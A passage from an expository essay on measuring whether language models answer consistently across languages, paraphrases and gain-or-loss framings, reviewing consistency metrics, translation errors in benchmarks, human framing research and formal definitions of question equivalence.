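Here q_l is question q in language l, and P holds between any two texts that translate each other.

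Translation looks like a firmer standard than paraphrase because it is a profession, with training, reviewers and clients who complain about errors. Many parallel texts (the same document in several languages) also exist for reasons unrelated to language models. Swiss voters, for example, decide on the same national proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on Swiss votes in all four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 97.9% of the votes, but Mistral did so on only 50.0%.

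Mistral's changes of vote between languages are hard to justify, because a vote has no correct answer that a model might know in one language but not another, and the proposal concerns the same country whichever language the voter reads. Most questions don't meet both conditions, so a changed answer can be easier to justify.

### What a translation adds and drops

Speakers of different languages have to specify different things. "I'm allergic to aspirin" doesn't reveal the speaker's sex, but someone translating it into Spanish has to choose between "alérgico" and "alérgica." A model that reads "alérgica" might sensibly add a warning about taking ibuprofen in pregnancy. In Japanese, "the tablet" and "the tablets" usually become the same noun, although the dose can affect how long someone should wait before drinking. Mandarin verbs don't change for tense, so a translator may have to add a word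 to show that the person has already taken the pill. Someone translating into German must choose a polite or a familiar "you," which could affect the tone of the reply.

A natural translation can also specify something the original left open. For *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) told their translators to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset." An Israeli might well say "Knesset," but the word would reveal which country the question was about.

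Whether translation gives an equivalence relation depends on how many translations count. If a program always translates a given English question into the same Japanese text, then "has the same Japanese translation as" is an equivalence relation on English questions. This relation is exact, but it may group questions that differ only in "tablet" versus "tablets" and separate two good paraphrases that the program translates differently. If every acceptable translation counts, then "shares a translation with" is only a tolerance relation, and a chain of small changes can again link questions with different meanings.

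### Measuring agreement

Early work compared wordings within each language. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (Fierro and Søgaard, 2022) extended ParaRel, the English test of reworded facts, to 45 more languages as mParaRel. The multilingual model mBERT was as inconsistent in English as the English-only BERT, and even more inconsistent in the other languages. Some of the difference between English and the other languages may come from the data. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) notes that names in mParaRel may have stayed untranslated if Wikidata, a public database of facts, had no translation.

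The simplest measure across languages, which *MuBench* (2025) applies to 61 of them, is the share of questions on which the model's top choice is the same. An older measure considers only correct answers:

overlap = (questions right in both languages) / (questions right in at least one)

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) uses an overlap of this kind for 1,197 facts in 12 languages.

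Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted to give credit for matching wrong answers too, since these suggest that the two languages draw on shared knowledge. Their measure, RankC, compares how the model ranks a list of N candidate answers in each language. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common, and the score for a question is

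Σ wⱼ × P@j, where wⱼ = e^(N−j) / Σₖ e^(N−k)

Both sums run from 1 to N, and RankC is the average score over all questions. With three candidates, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the English ranking for "Steve Jobs worked for" is Apple, Nintendo, Google. A Spanish ranking of Apple, Google, Nintendo scores 0.88, and a Spanish ranking of Nintendo, Apple, Google scores 0.33.

RankC was low for all three main models on 6,792 queries in 17 languages. It was lowest for BLOOM-3b, at 25%, and a fivefold increase in BLOOM's size raised the average by only about two points.

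RankC scores should be compared with chance, because even random rankings overlap. On average, the top j of two random rankings of N candidates share j/N of their candidates, so the formula gives random rankings a score of about 16% with ten candidates and 38% with four. BLOOM-3b's questions had almost ten candidates on average, so its 25% is not far above chance.

Consistency scores on tests with different numbers of options aren't comparable either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that three small open models scored 35% to 42% on a version of the same fact test and 65% to 67% on a four-option exam. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, these ranges become roughly 0.23 to 0.31 and 0.44 to 0.46. The models were still more consistent on the exam, but by less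 than the raw scores suggest.

The Swiss results have a similar problem. Grok answered yes on only 6% to 17% of votes, depending on the language. If its answers in the four languages were independent, they would still all match 61% of the time. DeepSeek answered yes on 54% to 60%, so its answers would all match only 14% of the time under the same assumption. Measured consistency was almost the same for Grok (83.3%) and DeepSeek (81.2%), but DeepSeek's is much better evidence that the model treats the four versions alike.

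### Inconsistency or ignorance?

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 80% in Spanish. If its errors are independent, both answers are right only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The same two accuracies are compatible with quite different patterns:

| Errors in the two languages | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the same questions | 80% | 0% | 20% |
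| Independent | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Never on the same question | 60% | 40% | 0% |

A model that errs on the same questions in both languages may still give different wrong answers because it is guessing. Asking twice in English could produce the same kind of disagreement. The 32% in the independent case is harder to interpret. The model may reliably answer some questions only in English and others only in Spanish, or it may have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time, in either language. Repeating the questions in one language would distinguish these possibilities.

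One way to adjust for accuracy is to compare b, the share of questions with both answers right, with the lowest value we would expect by chance and the highest value possible:

(b − a₁a₂) / (min(a₁, a₂) − a₁a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. If b is 72% in the example, the result is (0.72 − 0.64) / (0.80 − 0.64) = 0.5. This is still an imperfect measure of shared knowledge, because some questions are easy in every language.

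Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, take the difficulty of each question into account. They ask it ten times in a source language and ten times in each of the others, and record the shares of correct answers, s and t (averaged over the other languages). Their Hardness Adjusted Transfer score is the slope of the best line t = ms through the origin:

m = Σ st / Σ s²

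If a model has an 80% chance of success on every question in both languages, the true slope is 1. But in one Spanish run, it would get only 80% of the questions it got right in one English run, which looks like a failure to transfer knowledge. Ten runs leave some noise in s, which makes the estimated slope slightly too low.

The adjustment can change the conclusion. On one test of facts, GPT-OSS-120B was right 25.4% of the time outside the source language and GPT-OSS-20B was right 18.0% of the time, but both had a transfer score of about 0.82. The larger model had learned more facts, but about the same share of them transferred to other languages.

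Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, use another adjustment to compare two ways of prompting a model. They sort pairs of answers into three states s (both right, one right or both wrong) and calculate

expected agreement = Σ P_old(agree | s) × P_new(s)

We would expect this level of agreement if the new method changed only how often each state occurs. When models tried each question in a fixed set of languages and took the majority answer, agreement was 6 points higher than expected.

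However, two right answers nearly always agree, and a right answer rarely agrees with a wrong one. Most of the extra agreement therefore probably comes from pairs where both answers are wrong, which does little to help users. The method also counts a fall in pairs with only one right answer as a gain in accuracy, although these are the inconsistencies users would most want to remove.

### Knowledge that stays in one language

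Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On school mathematics, the median transfer score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones, and on a multiple-choice exam it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. They found no such progress on ECLeKTic, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of its 12 languages. Transfer there was also weaker between languages with different scripts (62%) than between those with the same script (79%). Models apparently transfer reasoning well between languages but often fail to transfer obscure facts.

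A fact's absence from the training text in one language matters only if the model can't transfer it from another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by training a model further on Persian text that never mentioned the subjects of the later questions. The model's transfer score from English to Persian was 39.9%, so some of what it had learned in English was available in Persian, but most was not. A control model helped rule out the possibility that the transferred facts were simply easier.

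Diskind and colleagues also asked the model about facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages tested. Even with this coverage, the model was right only about 55% of the time when it answered directly in the language of the question. Taking a majority vote over answers reached through different languages raised this to 72%, which suggests that the model often had stored the facts but failed to retrieve them.

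Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that most such failures are random variation around the right answer. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could correctly give 1992 as the founding year of the organization Kreeda Bharti in Hindi. In other languages its answers varied widely but averaged close to 1992. Across five models, they estimate that averaging or voting over ten answers made the answers in different languages match on about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of questions from a multiple-choice test. The ECLeKTic estimate relies on sentence embeddings, which can miss differences between numbers, and about 18% of ECLeKTic questions ask for a year.

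Removing the randomness is not enough by itself. With the temperature at zero, Gemini gave the same wrong answer for Kreeda Bharti, 1986, on every run.

Even small models' knowledge overlaps a good deal across languages. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages from Wikidata. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 54.2% accuracy in nine widely used languages and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. It answered only 5.3% of the test questions correctly in all 12 languages, but if its errors were independent across languages, the figure would be about 0.03%.

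### When the translation is wrong

Some apparent failures come from translation errors. MGSM is a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found errors in the translations that changed the answers. The German version left out the "not" in a question about how many girls are "not in" the girl scouts, and it changed the price of an orange from "5 less" than a watermelon to "5 times less."

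On the original data, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. About ten points of the gap disappeared when the scoring program recognized French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand. Correcting the questions raised the French score by another 8.4 points. The English score also rose, because some of the original questions were ambiguous. The final gap was 1.2 points, or three questions.

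To find the errors, they looked for questions that most strong models failed and had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again. This misses errors that models can work around. One translation said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday," but most models guessed what it meant and solved the problem, so people found the error only when they read the question.

Newer datasets have more checks, but not all of them are done by people. For PolyFact, Gemma 3 27B wrote the questions and GPT-4o judged them with web access, agreeing with human annotators 91% of the time. Language models also helped to review every test question in every language. Human checking is easier for *Location Not Found*, which has 44 questions compared with PolyFact's 58,807. A second bilingual annotator checked each translation, and the researchers then reviewed the results.

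### Where does the asker live?

Even a perfect translation can change the right answer. "What is the emergency phone number?" has no single answer in English, but someone who asks it in Italian probably lives in Italy. A specification that requires the same answer in every language would penalize a model for using this clue and reward one that always answers 911.

Models already tend to favor American answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, without naming a country. Across 11 languages other than English, the models' replies contained the American answer 50% of the time, although it was correct for only 26% of the relevant places. Usually the models added it to a correct local answer, but in 6.5% of replies it replaced the local answer. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches models to follow requests, strengthened the American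 bias.

A tester could remove the ambiguity by stating the location in every version. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) did this for a medical case and counted how often a model recommended the emergency room, with 30 runs per condition:

| Language | No location | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Japanese | 0.0% | 46.7% |
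| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |

The large changes outside English suggest that the model had been inferring location from language. But stating the location didn't make its responses agree across languages. The gap between English and Chinese grew from 10 points to about 57. Different health systems can't explain that gap when both users say they are in the United States.

People also disagree about which questions should have the same answer everywhere. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favored adapting medical answers to the asker's culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. How a drug works doesn't depend on the country, but official advice can differ. American guidelines on osteoporosis use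 a risk calculator with about ten variables, and those in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50.

Training a model to be consistent across languages could erase legitimate differences, for instance by making it recommend tipping in Japan. Qi and colleagues (2026) tested for this after training models to rank answers alike across languages. The training raised RankC for every model and test, and it did not systematically harm performance on culture-dependent multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote their own answers, accuracy sometimes fell slightly in languages other than English.

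### Is there a right translation?

The problems so far have been practical, and a careful translator could avoid many of them. Quine, who doubted that anyone could define synonymy, had a more basic objection. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai." The word could mean "rabbit," "undetached part of a rabbit," or "brief stage in a rabbit's life," since all three are present whenever a rabbit is.

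Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first need to translate "the same as," and the phrase chosen might instead mean "belongs with." Quine concluded that two translation manuals could conflict even if both fit everything the speakers say and do, and that no further fact would make either one correct.

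The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that science ordinarily faces this problem. Evidence never proves a physical theory either, but we don't conclude that there are no physical facts. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because even all the physical facts would be compatible with both manuals. The philosopher Gareth Evans later pointed out that the way speakers combine words narrows the possible translations. If they refuse to call a brown rabbit with a white foot a "white gavagai," then "gavagai" probably doesn't mean "rabbit part." Someone defending the odd manual can reinterpret "white" as well, but needs more such reinterpretations with each new combination.

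Chomsky's reply seems right about how linguists should choose between manuals, though it doesn't refute Quine's claim that nothing makes the choice correct. The dispute matters less for testing, because manuals that fit all of the speakers' behavior also predict which answers they will accept, so a model's reply about rabbits should be acceptable under any of them. But if Quine is right, translation can't supply the fact about sameness of meaning that he thought paraphrase lacked. It depends on agreement among translators, just as paraphrase depends on agreement among speakers.

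Santos and Barreiro (2025), in *Paraphrase and translation*, suggest a more modest goal. They argue that both fields work with near-equivalence and should try to formalize that. One of their examples is a model by the linguists Philip Edmonds and Graeme Hirst, which groups near-synonyms such as "error" and "blunder" under one broad concept and records how they differ in meaning, attitude and style. Another is a method for grading answers to complex questions, in which assessors list the essential pieces of information beforehand and check which ones each answer contains.

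This would help a tester more than a single similarity score. For "alérgica," the record would show that the translation had added the speaker's sex, and the tester could decide whether that mattered for the question. A list of essential information could also serve as ≈, since two replies in different languages might match if they contained the same items. But Santos and Barreiro don't supply the formalization. They note that even a few near-synonyms require a lot of information, and someone still has to decide which parts of the meaning are essential.

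### Translating there and back

Translation can also produce paraphrases within one language. In back-translation, a program translates an English sentence into, say, Czech and then back into English. If the result is worded differently from the original, it is a candidate paraphrase. Santos and Barreiro describe a related shortcut by John Wieting and Kevin Gimpel, who started from existing pairs of English and Czech sentences and machine-translated the Czech side into English. Their dataset contains 50 million paraphrases.

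If p(z | x) is the probability of translating x as z, and p(y | z) is the probability of translating z back as y, then the probability of getting y from x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | z)

where the sum covers all intermediate translations z. The second translator sees only z, so it has to guess anything that the first translation dropped. Suppose "I took the tablets" always becomes a Japanese sentence that doesn't show number, and 60% of translations back into English say "tablet." The most probable "paraphrase" then changes the dose, even though both translations were acceptable.

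Words with several meanings cause similar errors. The Spanish verb "tomar" can mean "to take" (a pill, for example) or "to drink", so "What can I take after drinking?" could come back from Spanish as "What can I drink after drinking?" Errors can also accumulate over repeated round trips, as they did in the earlier experiment with Thai.

Researchers also use back-translation to check translations, and it would expose the missing "not" in the question about the girl scouts. But translating back can introduce an error into a good translation or correct an error in a bad one. A model that can correct "Thursday" to "Tuesday" when it solves a problem might also do so when it translates the problem back.

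## When should a change of wording change the answer?

Two wordings that mean the same thing may still call for different answers, because people also learn something from a speaker's choice of wording, and some of what they learn can bear on the answer. Even a perfect test for sameness of meaning would therefore not be enough to decide whether a model should answer both wordings the same way.

Description invariance, a norm in decision theory, closely resembles the invariance specification. It requires that equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) call it "normatively essential but descriptively invalid," meaning that rational people would obey it but real people often don't.

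The standard violation comes from their earlier paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Each group saw one version:

| Version | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
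| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die, so both groups faced the same two programs. Psychologists call each description a frame and the difference between the groups' choices a framing effect.

### What a choice of words conveys

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent descriptions of ground beef, yet people rate the beef more highly when they read "75% lean." The psychologists Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that this need not be irrational. A shopper who reads "75% lean" also knows that someone chose to describe the beef that way, and speakers don't choose between equivalent descriptions at random.

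The argument takes one step of probability theory. Suppose a speaker will use either description A or description B, and is more likely to use A if some background condition C holds:

Pr("A" | C) > Pr("A" | not C)

It follows that C is more probable after a listener hears A than after the listener hears B:

Pr(C | "A") > Pr(C | "B")

To see whether speakers behave like this, Sher and McKenzie had people roll a six-sided die six times and describe the outcome. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. Hidden weights varied how often each color came up. When each color came up three times, 83% of the people with a mostly white die reported how often black had come up, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than its number of sides would suggest.

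A listener who thinks both kinds of die equally likely can therefore learn about the die from the speaker's choice of wording, even though both sentences describe the same rolls. If the speaker says "black came up three times out of six," the probability that the die is mostly white is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker says "white came up three times out of six," it is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

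Sher and McKenzie therefore replace logical equivalence with information equivalence. Two wordings are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's selection of one over the other. Rationality requires description invariance only for such wordings. "25% fat" and "75% lean" are not information equivalent, at least for a shopper who doesn't know how fatty ground beef usually is.

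### From inference to judgment

This shows that listeners could reasonably respond to a frame, but not that they do so because of inference. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) separated the inference from the frame. They asked 414 students about a high school basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. One group rated his value to a team from 0 to 10. A second group estimated how often a typical player scores. A third group rated the player after reading one of these estimates and a complete description of his record ("made 40% of his shots and missed 60%"), so they never saw a one-sided frame.

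| Task | "Made 40%" | "Missed 60%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the player from one frame | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimate the share of shots a typical player makes | 42.1% | 49.0% |
| Rate the player from another person's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

In the last row, the columns show which frame the person making the estimate had seen. Those estimates alone reproduced about two thirds of the original gap in ratings. The difference between the estimates falls just short of significance if the analysis includes eight people who had repeated the player's own score.

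If frames work by filling in missing knowledge, they should matter less to experts. In a second experiment with 364 people, the frame moved ratings of a professional team's potential recruit by an estimated 2.27 points among those who got every question on a basketball quiz wrong, and by 0.56 among those who got every question right. Basketball knowledge made no difference to a framing effect about a medical treatment. However, the basketball pattern appeared only among women, and men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

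Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested the explanation by varying the speaker's freedom and motives in six experiments with 1,211 people. A frame should convey less if the speaker had little freedom to choose it or has reason to mislead. Putting speaker and listener in competition consistently weakened the framing effect. Restricting the speaker's choice weakened it only occasionally, which is hard to explain on Sher and McKenzie's account, because a wording that a speaker had to use conveys very little. Some listeners may not have taken the restriction into account, or may have responded to something else, such as the pleasant associations of a word like "winning."

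The explanation also doesn't clearly cover the disease problem. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programs and asked them to describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people described the gamble by both its good and its bad outcome, whereas the original problem puts both programs in the same frame. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues accept in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025) that nobody has shown why a shared frame should favor one program.

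Description invariance assumes that a rational person always has a settled preference or is exactly indifferent. But someone may have no settled view on whether to save 200 people for certain or gamble on saving everyone. If they choose differently under different descriptions, that doesn't show that either choice was wrong.

Such choices can still be wrong in combination. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions at once, one about gains and one about losses, and 73% chose a pair of options that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair that only 3% chose had the same chances but left people $10 better off either way. When another 86 people saw the combined gambles written out, all of them chose the better one. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such situations are common outside the laboratory. These situations may matter more for a model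 that makes thousands of related decisions for one company.

### Framing effects in language models

Language models show framing effects too, sometimes much larger than people's. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four problems like the disease problem, each in a gain version and a loss version. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often in the loss versions. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, choosing the safe option 84% of the time in the gain versions and 5% in the loss versions.

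The models could also read up to four cards with further details before choosing. This reduced GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The reductions are hard to interpret because most of the details counted against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so anything that made the gamble look worse would have narrowed the gap.

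None of the six models reasoned at length before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning were insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were more sensitive than people. But under the paper's formula, a model is consistent if it picks an option under gains as often as it rejects that option under losses. This suggests that the loss versions turned winnings into actual losses, which reverses which gamble is better. If so, the result is more about whether models calculate consistently than about whether their answers change when the same outcome is described differently.

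Requests for advice are closer to ordinary use. In another 2026 study, described by Chandramouli and Gernand, Zhang and colleagues stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss in high-stakes requests. Across seven models, the kind of recommendation changed in about a third of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than outright reversals.

The information conveyed by a frame is a weak reason for a model to change its answer. Experts in Leong and colleagues' study were harder to sway because they already knew what was typical. A model that knows the typical survival rate for an operation likewise learns little from whether a patient writes "90% survive" or "10% die." Unsettled preferences are a better reason, since neither program in the disease problem is clearly right. Even so, a tester could reasonably forbid a model from giving two officials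 opposite advice about the same outbreak because one wrote "saved" and the other "die."

### What a question reveals about the asker

In the framing experiments, the speaker often knows something the listener doesn't. A person who asks a model about ibuprofen usually knows less about the drug than the model does, but more about their own situation. The wording of the question is therefore poor evidence about ibuprofen but fairly good evidence about the person.

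The question "Why is it dangerous to drink on ibuprofen?" presupposes that it is dangerous. A good reply treats this as evidence of what the asker believes and corrects the belief if it is exaggerated, without mistaking it for evidence about the drug. *FramingQA* (2026) tests for this error in law, medicine, finance and robotics by naming either the correct answer or a wrong one in the question. Models gave inconsistent answers when the question changed, even though the factual evidence stayed the same.

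People sometimes make the same mistake. For *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), participants read a report that girls and boys had scored equally well in mathematics. One version said that girls do as well as boys, and the other that boys do as well as girls. Participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled:

| Participants | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" |
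| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited these sentences as an influence | 51% | 29% |
| Did not cite them | 77% | 35% |

In this experiment and a follow-up (1,593 people in all), those who were better at inferring a writer's beliefs from such sentences were more likely to favor the group used as the standard. Holmes and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't so irrational. The inference about the writer is sensible, since someone who writes "girls do as well as boys" may well think of boys as the standard. But the report summarized the scores of about seven million students, so the writer's attitude should have had almost no effect on which group readers favored.

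The participants who cited the sentences seem to have noticed the implication and resisted it. They were swayed as much as everyone else when the sentences compared children from Montana and Wyoming, where there was no stereotype to resist. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for deliberate resistance is indirect. Still, a listener can apparently notice a cue and choose not to act on it, and an invariance specification might require a model to do the same.

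Here are some ways to ask whether ibuprofen and alcohol mix:

| Wording | What it suggests | What a reply might reasonably change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is ethanol contraindicated with ibuprofen?" | medical training | vocabulary and detail |
| "quick, can i drink on ibuprofen??" | urgency | put the answer first |
| "Can I drink after taking Nurofen?" | the asker may live in Britain | which health service to call |
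| "May I drink after taking ibuprofen?" | a formal manner | nothing of substance |
| "I ain't took nothing but ibuprofen, can I drink?" | a dialect | nothing of substance |

Using the first three cues would probably help the asker, although a model can guess the asker's location wrongly, for example when it relies on the language of the question. The use of "may" instead of "can" is irrelevant.

Dialect is a harder case because it may help predict what a person wants and still be unfair to use. Suppose 60% of people who write standard English want a technical explanation, compared with 40% of people who write in some dialect. A model that gives each person the version they are more likely to want, judging by dialect alone, would give the technical version to everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. A modest difference between the groups becomes a complete difference in treatment,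 and the dialect writers who wanted a technical explanation miss out on it because of how they write.

A model might also do this without using dialect directly. If it estimates expertise from the whole message, nonstandard grammar could lower the estimate even when the asker is a nurse. A specification could allow a model to judge expertise by the word "contraindicated" but not by "ain't." Checking this requires more than one version of each question, since *DeFrame* (2026) found that a model's measured social bias depends substantially on how the test frames its questions.

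Cues that help honest askers can also help dishonest ones. If a model gives out information about overdoses when a question uses clinical vocabulary, people who want that information for bad reasons will learn to write like doctors. Ghasemi and colleagues' participants relied less on a speaker's framing when the speaker was a competitor. A model may need similar caution when the stakes are high.

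### Listing the permitted inferences

A tester can build these decisions into the formula. Let A be a list of facts about the asker that the model may infer from wording, such as expertise and urgency. The requirement becomes:

for all x and y in D: if P(x, y), and Pr(a | x) = Pr(a | y) for every a in A, then f(x) ≈ f(y)

This is the original specification when the list is empty, but it requires almost nothing when the list includes every possible fact, because hardly any two wordings give exactly the same evidence about everything. In practice, the equality would need some tolerance.

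The rule for comparing outputs also has to reflect the list. Clinical vocabulary may justify a more technical reply, but it shouldn't change the number of hours someone has to wait. A tester could therefore compare the medical advice strictly and ignore the style. A model that learned to ignore wording altogether would also fail, because it would give an anxious patient and a pharmacist the same reply.

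Whether a change of wording should change the answer is partly an empirical question. In their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie note that one can usually check logical equivalence by inspection, but checking information equivalence requires studying how speakers choose their words. A tester would need similar evidence about how doctors, worried parents and speakers of different dialects phrase their questions.

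Measuring how similar two wordings are, or how much they reveal about the asker, does not determine whether the answer should change. Replacing "ibuprofen" with "Nurofen" and replacing "haven't taken anything" with "ain't took nothing" might change a question equally by some measure of similarity, and might reveal equally much about the asker. A tester may still want to permit an inference in one case and forbid it in the other because of a view about fair treatment, which isn't a property of the two texts.

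People also disagree about simpler cases. McKenzie and colleagues told participants that a doctor could describe a treatment as curing 80% of patients or as leaving 20% sick, and showed them a pie chart to make the equivalence plain. Just over half thought it would be in a patient's interest to let the doctor's choice of description influence them. Arguments for and against made no significant difference.

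### Questions where the asker doesn't matter

Many questions have the same right answer whoever asks them, so nothing a model could infer about the asker from the wording would justify a different answer. One wording of "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" may suggest a student and another may suggest someone doing a crossword, but the answer is George Eliot for both.

Most short factual questions and school mathematics problems are of this kind. When a model in Faghih and colleagues' study switched from a right answer to a wrong one on such a question, it couldn't have been responding to a legitimate cue, provided the rewording was sound. For these questions, a tester can leave A empty and lose little.

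The subject of a question doesn't always show whether a change of wording should change the answer. An American spelling elsewhere in the message is a good reason to answer the physics question "At what temperature does water boil?" with 212°F instead of 100°C. A sensible rule for comparing outputs would treat these as the same answer. It couldn't treat different waiting times as the same answer to "How long should I wait to drink after taking ibuprofen?", because the right wait depends on the dose and on how regularly the person takes the drug. A phrase such as "my usual ibuprofen" may be the model's only clue to either.

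## Can the task or a formal source define equivalence?

When a question has the same right answer whoever asks it, a tester may be able to avoid sameness of meaning altogether. Two questions could count as equivalent if they have the same acceptable answers. If A(x) is the set of acceptable answers to question x, the relation is:

P(x, y) if and only if A(x) = A(y)

This is an equivalence relation because equality of sets is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so no chain of equivalent rewordings can join two questions with different answers. In the ibuprofen chain, the class would change wherever the acceptable answer changes. Questions 3 and 4, which leave the order unclear, might form their own class, in which a reply has to cover both orders.

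But the relation also holds between unrelated questions. "Is Paris in France?" and "Is 7 a prime number?" both have the answer yes, so they count as equivalent, along with every other question whose answer is yes. A model that gets one right and the other wrong has made a mistake, but not because of the wording.

The obvious repair is to require the same acceptable answers in every possible situation w:

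P(x, y) if and only if A(x, w) = A(y, w) for every w

If Paris were in Belgium, the first answer would be no and the second would still be yes, so the two questions are no longer equivalent. This test is nearly the same as mutual entailment between questions, and it also depends on what the questions mean, which the pharmacist and the casual reader disagree about. But people may find "Would this reply do for both people?" easier to answer than "Do these mean the same?" because it is more concrete.

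### Does invariance reduce to correctness?

One objection to defining P by acceptable answers is that it makes the specification pointless. If every question has exactly one acceptable answer, a model that answers everything correctly passes, and every violation includes a wrong answer. A tester who knows the right answers could just check the model's answers against them.

However, a metamorphic test needs no answer key, because a tester can know that two questions have the same answer without knowing what it is. If the model answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong.

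Suppose a model answers ten wordings of a question, giving one answer six times, another three times and a third once. At most six replies are right, so at least four are wrong. In general, if the most common of n answers occurs m times, at least n − m are wrong. Averaging (n − m)/n over a list of questions gives a lower limit on the model's error rate. The true rate may be much higher, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a lower limit of zero. Invariance is therefore a weaker requirement than correctness, but it is easier to check.

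When a question has several acceptable answers, a model can violate invariance without making an error, as with "son" and "successor" for Charles II. If the tester counts any two acceptable answers as equivalent, the specification reduces to correctness. A tester who requires the same answer both times is asking for more than correctness and needs a separate justification. There isn't one when the model is asked to name a continent and any continent will do. But if two students hand in identical essays and a model gives one a B and the other a B+ because their teachers worded the request differently, the students have a fair complaint even if both grades are defensible.

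### An oracle and a rule

Some researchers accept the reduction to correctness. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, define what they call semantic robustness from three parts:

- An oracle is an idealized judge that performs the task perfectly and rejects any text to which the task doesn't apply. An oracle for film reviews labels "the movie was not good" negative and rejects a recipe for risotto.
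- A linguistic rule turns a text into a set of variants, none of which the oracle rejects.
- The tolerance τ limits how much worse the model may do on the variants.

Let p be the model's performance on the task, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score, and let p′ be its performance on the variants. The model is robust to the rule if the average of p′ is at least p − τ.

One of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's rules reverses the correct label by turning "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" and "a bad film," and a robust model has to change its label to match. Their definition therefore compares the model's output on each variant with the correct label for that variant, not with its output on the original. This requires no paraphrase relation, but it does require correct labels for the variants. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska maintain that the variants are guaranteed to preserve the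 meaning, as far as the task is concerned, because the oracle can reject texts. By their own definition, though, the oracle guarantees only that each variant is still a film review, so it would accept "a dull thriller" as a variant of "the movie was good."

They propose this definition to replace balls in embedding space, which contain every point within a fixed distance of a text. Most of those points correspond to no text, and a few harmful ones can stop a tester from verifying a much larger safe region. Balls around individual words also allow only word-for-word substitutions. They can cover "the film was nice" as a variant of "the movie was good," but not "an enjoyable thriller." Because "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, an embedding model may put them close together, so requiring the same label throughout a large enough ball would mean labeling a good review and a bad one the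 same way.

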